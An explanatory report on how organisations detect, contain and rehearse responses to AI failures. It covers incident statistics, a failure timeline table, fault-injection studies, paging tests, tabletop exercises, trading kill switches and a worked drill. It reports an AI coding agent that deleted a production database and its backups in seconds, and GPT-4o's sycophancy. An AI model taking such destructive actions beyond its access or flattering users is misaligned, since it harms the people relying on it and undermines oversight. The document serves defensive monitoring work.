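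Crane had the authority to respond and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But recovery depended on Railway, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payments, calendars and emails.

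Railway eventually recovered everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for the company that it keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has now added one, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

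Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had given an agent access to a token whose powers nobody there had checked. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit promised to separate test databases from live ones after the similar deletion there, but this doesn't protect other suppliers' customers.

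### What organisations are reported to do

Four companies are too few to show how organisations usually respond. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which supplied 7,027 of the entries. They used one news article to represent each entry.

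A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed what anyone had done in response to the incident. It found at least one response in 6,902 articles, but a formatting error removed nine of those. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 articles up to five labels from a list of 32 response types. The researchers took 23 types from a taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, compiled at MIT from published frameworks. They added nine to cover other responses they found in the articles, including lawsuits, compensation, restrictions on a system and denial.

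The most common response was investigating the incident, in 33% of the classified entries across the three collections, followed by reporting it (31%) and action by courts or police (24%). Restrictions on the system or its use, which come closest to containment, appeared in 20% to 25% of entries, depending on the collection. The organisation responsible denied or avoided the issue in 3% to 4%.

The labelling seems reasonably consistent. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices, and the model agreed with each of them (kappa of 0.84 and 0.88) more closely than they agreed with each other (0.76). But the people and the model all worked from the category names without definitions, so they could agree on a label and still misapply it. In the paper's own case studies, for example, neither entry about the news site CNET received a restriction label, although CNET paused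 its AI-written articles after finding errors in them. An entry about false statements by ChatGPT received one because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended a different product.

The larger difficulty is that newspapers report public responses, such as lawsuits, far more often than responses that usually stay internal, such as rollbacks. Articles also describe promised and completed work in the same terms, and the labels don't separate the two. The figure for denial is probably too low, because companies that stay silent rarely make the news. Popchanovska and colleagues say that their taxonomy describes publicly reported responses and doesn't measure whether they worked.

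A single article can also leave out later developments in an incident. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry dated three days after the deletion, records significant data loss but not the recovery or Railway's new 48-hour delay.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Published failures are a selected sample that makes monitors in particular look less effective than they are. Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year and its monitors catch 90 of them before any customer notices. Nobody writes about those. Customers discover the other ten, and the company publishes reviews of five. Every published review then begins with user complaints, and a reader could easily conclude that the monitors never work.

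Many failures leave almost no public trace. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deployment. Some may have done so because of cost or poor sales, and very few have published a review of what happened. Smaller faults may appear only in a service notice. Zendesk (2026), which sells customer-service software, reported that a problem at OpenAI had slowed its AI agents or caused errors for 52 minutes on 19 June. Its response was to wait for OpenAI to recover.

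The public usually learns of quick containment only by accident. In July 2026 the toilet-paper seller Who Gives A Crap mistakenly told a customer that $69.50 would buy 24 rolls instead of 48, and the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure. According to CX Foundation (2026), the company said it had immediately shut down the agent and sent a correction. The public heard about this case because the news site SmartCompany picked up the story.

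The sample also favours companies that explain their failures publicly. Anthropic accounts for six of the eight failures in the table below because it published dates for each one. This doesn't show that its products fail more often than those of a company that publishes nothing. Companies also choose what to include. OpenAI's shorter review doesn't mention the testers' doubts, so anyone who read only that review would think the problem was detection alone.

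These cases therefore show what can go wrong, even at companies with a lot of expertise and money. They are poor evidence of how often it does, and they can't establish how reliable monitors are in general. The delays within each failure can still be compared, since the dates come from the companies' own records. People gave the first useful signal in every case, as the nurses did with Michigan's sepsis model. After that, the delays had different causes. Anthropic mostly struggled to find its faults, OpenAI had already made its worst decision before the launch, and PocketOS had to wait for a supplier. None of the provider reviews names the person who made the decisions, so they can't show whether a named owner would have acted sooner.

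| Failure | Began | First signal | Decision | What contained it | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Users' complaints | Anthropic opened an investigation in late August | Corrected routing | 30 days to first fix |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Users' complaints | Same investigation | Rollback | 8 days |
| Claude: wrong token choices | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Users' complaints | Same investigation; Anthropic also rolled back a model on which it couldn't reproduce the fault | Rollback, one model at a time | About 10 days to first fix |
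| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Users' complaints | Anthropic kept the setting at first, then reversed it | Old default restored | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users' complaints | Anthropic spent over a week finding the cause | Corrected code | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limits | 16 April 2026 | Users' complaints, then a wider test | Anthropic removed the instruction as soon as the test showed a drop | Old prompt restored | 4 days |
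| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch, then users' feedback | OpenAI launched despite the doubts and reversed course on the Sunday | Prompt edit, then rollback | About 3 days to the edit, 5 to the end of the rollback |
| PocketOS: deleted database | 24 April 2026 | The founder's discovery | The founder alerted Railway within 10 minutes | Nothing stopped the deletion; an old backup, then Railway's recovery, restored the data | 9 seconds to delete, more than 30 hours to full recovery |

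## How the response system is tested

Published failures mostly happened at other organisations, and a quiet year may mean only that nothing has gone badly wrong yet. To find out how its own monitors, owner and playbook would perform, a team has to stage a failure. Paperwork is a poor substitute. Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a finished assessment can't prove that defences and procedures will work in combination. The usual tests, from the cheapest to the most realistic, are:

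| Test | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded incident | A monitor or a written rule | People, controls and new kinds of fault |
| Planted fault or artificial drift | A monitor, or an agent and its tools | People and controls |
| Test page | Alerting software, phones, the on-call rota | Judgement about the fault |
| Discussion exercise | Owner, engineers, lawyers, support staff | The software |
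| Live drill | The whole chain, including a real rollback | Surprise |
| Unannounced drill | The whole chain, with staff unprepared | Faults nobody thought of planting |

### Replaying old incidents

A replay tests a monitor using only stored data. The team feeds the logs of a past incident through the monitor in their original order and notes when it would have raised an alert. The team also replays some ordinary weeks, because a monitor that catches every past incident is still no use if it raises false alerts every day.

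When a team tests a monitor on a past incident, it should give the monitor only the information available at the time. If the retailer tests a new grader on data from the Monday of the returns fault, the grader needs the policy page as it stood that morning. If the team has already adjusted the grader until it caught that fault, catching it again proves nothing, so the team should set aside a few incidents for testing that nobody has used for tuning.

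After a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused it. Earlier reviews had missed the bug. This time, Anthropic also gave the reviewer the other code repositories it needed to understand the change. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to the reviewer.

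The result suggests that extra context wasn't enough for the older model. But it comes from one bug, and by then Anthropic knew which change was faulty and which repositories mattered. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without those repositories, or how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

Teams can test written rules by applying them to past cases, as Gomez and colleagues did when they tried their escalation criteria on ten documented cases. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) of ten trading firms found that some tested their algorithms on data from past periods of market stress and quickly added data from each new period, while others tried only a narrow range of scenarios. An AI team could keep a similar library of incidents, but a retailer with one serious incident every three months would add only four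 a year.

### Planting faults

To get more cases, the team can make its own. The hospital could brighten copies of last month's X-rays by 5%, 10% and 20% to find out how large a change has to be before its drift monitor reacts. The retailer could slip wrong answers into the grader's hourly sample of 100, which raises an alert at six contradictions. If the grader recognises every wrong answer and mistakenly flags 1.5% of the others, the chances are:

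| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance of an alert within the hour |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 2% | 13% |

The team can calculate these figures without running the test, but it needs the test to find out whether the grader recognises the wrong answers. If the grader misses half of them, the 98% falls to about 62%.

Each planted fault also needs a label in the logs, or somebody will later mistake it for a real one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that automatically labels each affected step as faulted.

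Chaos engineering is the deliberate breaking of live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix, whose Simian Army programs caused failures in the live service to check that it could survive them. The paper applies the same principles to AI agents. In most such tests, a program between the agent and its tools interferes with the results, for example by returning an error, delaying a reply or changing a value. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies similar faults in the messages that agents send one another.

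Agents handle visible faults much better than hidden ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested twelve types of fault on five agent configurations, ten times each. On average, the agents passed about nine in ten tests when a tool failed outright, but fewer than five in ten when it returned bad data.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) tested two models and three agent designs on 25 tasks, with and without faults. With faults, the average task-completion score, graded by a language model, fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, yet about 93% of the runs still finished. A monitor that counted only crashes and timeouts would therefore have missed most of the damage. The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one, but both were open-weight models well behind today's best.

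In 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain a fault, no fault reached the agent, sometimes because the agent answered without using its tools. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded those runs, the drop in the score grew from 60% to 67%. Testers should therefore check that a planted fault reached the agent before they count the result.

An agent that relies on a false report may have had no evidence that it was false. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a tool that reported a successful change to an airline reservation without making it. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those, it never saw any evidence against the report, in 27 it saw the evidence only after relying on it, and in 17 it had the evidence beforehand.

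All 101 runs count as failures, but they call for different remedies, as do people's failures in a drill. An owner who makes the wrong decision with the right figures on the screen may need training, while one who never received the figures needs a better dashboard.

### Sending a test page

A planted fault can show that a monitor raises an alert. To check that the alert will also wake an engineer, the team sends a test alert from the monitor through the alerting software to the engineer's phone. The test should start at the monitor because the test button in the alerting software skips the connection between the monitor and the software. The coffee-ordering agent's quality gate failed at a similar connection because nobody had linked the grader's scores to it.

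The engineer should sometimes leave the page unanswered on purpose. At the retailer, the backup's phone should then ring after ten minutes and the owner's after another ten. This catches an outdated number, a phone on silent, or a backup who has left the company.

The test takes a few minutes, so the team can run it often. If the path breaks without anyone noticing, it stays broken for an average of three or four days with weekly tests and six months with yearly tests.

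*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to test their emergency contact channels periodically, including the procedures for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU.

A successful paging test shows that someone acknowledged the alert, but not whether they would have judged the fault correctly or known how to stop it.

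### Talking through a failure

In a discussion exercise, also called a tabletop, a facilitator describes a failure in stages and the participants explain what they would do. The retailer's facilitator might begin on a Saturday evening, with the refund agent paying 90 customers twice while the owner is on a plane, then add a call from a journalist half an hour into the story. The exercise takes an afternoon and doesn't require running any software. It is useful for finding mistaken assumptions, such as when two people each believe that the other can stop the agent.

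Discussion-based exercises don't test whether a response works, because participants only describe what they would do. For example, someone may say they would switch off the agent, and nobody discovers that their login has expired.

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the first federal AI tabletop exercise with the private sector. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated security incident in an AI-enabled system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two exercises, both about how organisations work together on AI security incidents. The exercises may well have improved that cooperation, but they give little idea of how an organisation would handle other kinds of failure, such as an assistant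 using an outdated returns policy. The government's AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quote, is broader and calls for adding AI to existing incident-response practice in the public and private sectors.

Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, says in *Thought for the week* (2026) that many organisations have rehearsed their plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI incidents. This is his impression, not a survey finding. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tabletop exercises, along with drills in which one group attacks a system with hostile prompts and another defends it.

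At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Robert Saul, who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, urged organisations to include machine-learning engineers in exercises. These engineers know a model's history but may never have taken part in an incident response. A good exercise question from his talk is whether the team would stop an agent halfway through its work, roll back the model, or cut off its documents while other systems depend on them.

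Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI laboratories have also held war games about public anger after a catastrophe. These exercises cover the political response and don't test whether anyone could have contained the catastrophe.

### Stop switches in automated trading

Algorithmic trading firms have to test their controls. A 2017 EU regulation requires them to have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The EU's markets regulator calls this function essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected (ESMA, 2017).

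Once a year, the firm must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months. It must also test its continuity arrangements every year, including its procedures for shutting down an algorithm.

In its statement on algorithmic trading, the UK's bank supervisor, the PRA (2018), expects firms to check periodically that their kill switches work and how quickly they take effect. The written procedure should identify who may restart trading, and the firm should decide in advance what happens to orders it has already placed. The PRA also wants people who didn't write the code to test it, and to record any material differences between the test system and the live one.

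An AI deployer could copy most of this. But the yearly stress test must not affect live trading, so a firm can pass it without ever having stopped a live algorithm. This restriction is reasonable where a sudden stop could disturb the market, but testing on a separate system would probably not have revealed Knight Capital's mistake, which was on one of its eight live servers.

There is little public evidence of how well these switches work. The FCA found that some firms had no formal testing procedures and others hadn't settled who owned their trading controls, but its published findings don't cover how quickly a switch stops trading. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for national supervisors because their practices had diverged, including on how firms should test.

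### A drill for the retailer's assistant

The retailer's drill takes place on a Tuesday morning. Staff know the date but not the fault. A manager from another department leads it, using this plan:

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A new line in the live assistant's prompt gives the wrong guarantee for the Alder lamp, an invented product |
| Simulated customers | A program asks the assistant about the lamp 30 times an hour, alongside the 300 real conversations |
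| Who knows | The leader, two observers, and an engineer who isn't on call and can undo the fault |
| Observers | One sits with the engineer on call and the other at the support desk. They write down times, decisions and what people could see on their screens, and they don't help |
| Stopping rule | End the drill and restore the old prompt if a real customer asks about the lamp, a real incident begins, customers wait more than ten minutes for staff, or the fault is still there at noon |

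The lamp's page on the retailer's website lists a two-year guarantee. No menu or search result leads to the page, so customers are very unlikely to find it, but the grader can read it. The new line in the prompt gives the guarantee as five years. The previous prompt is identical except for that line, so a real rollback is safe. Under the playbook, the previous prompt is restored if wrong answers begin within a day of an edit.

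| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The faulty prompt goes live |
| 10:00 | The grader marks ten of 100 answers as contradictions, and the engineer's phone rings |
| 10:04 | The engineer acknowledges the alert |
| 10:19 | The engineer is satisfied that the fault is real and phones the owner, who doesn't answer |
| 10:31 | The deputy answers and agrees to a rollback |
| 10:38 | The engineer restores the old prompt, and the settings page shows the change |
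| 10:41 | The engineer puts a stored question to the live assistant several times, and some answers still promise five years |
| 10:52 | The engineer updates a fourth server that had kept the faulty prompt, and the wrong answers stop |

The team took 60 minutes to detect the fault, 4 to acknowledge the alert, 27 to decide what to do and 21 to contain the fault. In those 112 minutes, about 51 simulated customers got the wrong answer.

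The observers recorded what caused the delays. The engineer spent 12 minutes trying to reach someone with authority, although the inventory entry allows the engineer on call to stop the assistant without anyone else's approval. Dealing with the fourth server took another 14 minutes. If the engineer had trusted the settings page, the retailer would have recorded a successful rollback at 10:38 while about a quarter of the answers about the lamp were still wrong.

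A detection rate can't be measured from one fault, so over the previous eight weeks the leader had planted 30 others in the grader's samples. These covered prices, deliveries, returns and product safety, and the leader blocked their alerts before they reached anyone's phone. The grader detected all 30 and raised two false alarms in the same period.

On some drill days the leader should plant nothing. If the staff declare an incident anyway, they are too eager to find one.

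### What thirty catches prove

Thirty out of thirty sounds conclusive, but a monitor that misses 10% of faults would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). To find the highest miss rate that a perfect score reasonably allows, the team looks for the rate m at which that score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 faults, m is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the grader could still be missing almost one fault in ten. For any large test, m is approximately three divided by the number of faults.

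| Faults planted, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Anthropic's replay, with one bug, belongs in the first row. Four successful live drills, a year's worth for a team that runs one each quarter, belong in the second. If the grader had missed one of the 30 planted faults, the limit would have risen from 10% to about 15%. Drills are too few to prove a response reliable, and their main value is in finding particular weaknesses, such as the fourth server.

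The calculation also assumes 30 separate faults. If the leader had planted six faults five times each, and the grader always treated the copies alike, the test would have covered only six faults, and the limit would be 39%. The false-alarm figure is just as rough, since two false alarms in eight weeks are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from nearly one a week to one every seven or eight months.

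### Are rehearsed faults like real ones?

Testers plant the faults they can imagine, usually one at a time, at a definite moment, in an otherwise healthy system. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 overlapped, and one was intermittent. A grader that catches every planted fault may still miss overlapping or intermittent faults.

Small differences between the test system and the live one can also matter. In one comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the airline reservation back after changing it. Runs in which agents did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and runs in which they relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. If a team's test system included such a cue and its live system didn't, the test would overstate how often agents check their changes.

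Testers can base the faults they plant on records of past failures instead of imagining them. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to sort 57,240 discussions from public software projects, and matched the mix of planted faults to the failures it found. This is better than guessing, but people are more likely to report a lasting fault than one that disappears, and 91% of the faults in the resulting mix were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat the mix as a stress test, not a picture of normal operation. A deployer's own incidents and near misses would be a closer guide to normal operation, if it has enough of them.

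Outsiders can also help test the response system, because they don't share the team's assumptions. A 2026 external review found gaps in one laboratory's monitoring, and the laboratory then extended its coverage.

The objection is strongest against claims about detection. It matters much less for escalation and containment, because a dead phone, an engineer who waits for unnecessary permission or a server that keeps the old prompt would delay the response to almost any fault.

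### Drills without warning

Staff who know the date of a drill keep their phones close, reread the playbook and avoid other appointments. The four minutes it took to acknowledge the alert in Tuesday's drill is therefore probably close to the retailer's best time. In a surprise drill on a Sunday evening, the engineer might take 18 minutes, by which time the software should have paged the backup. The retailer can use the difference to judge how far to trust the times from its announced drills.

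West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that US government agencies should hold realistic, military-style exercises against cyberattacks, because checklists and plans alone don't expose blind spots. A similar argument supports unannounced exercises, but these have drawbacks. Staff who suspect that every alert is a drill may respond slowly to a real one. People also resent losing a night's sleep to an exercise, and a real failure may begin while they are busy with a simulated one.

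A few rules address most of these problems. Everyone treats an alert as real until the leader ends the drill. The leader checks beforehand that no sale or software release is under way, and anyone the drill wakes gets time off. The retailer can also tell staff that a drill will come within, say, the next eight weeks, without giving the date. Staff have then agreed to the drill in principle but can't stay on their best behaviour the whole time.

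Announced drills should come before unannounced ones, because a surprise drill teaches little to people who have never opened the playbook. Some shutdowns should never be a surprise. For example, a hospital shouldn't switch off its sepsis model without warning to see how the wards manage. It can test its paging at any hour, and rehearse the shutdown on a copy of the system with staff who know it is a drill.
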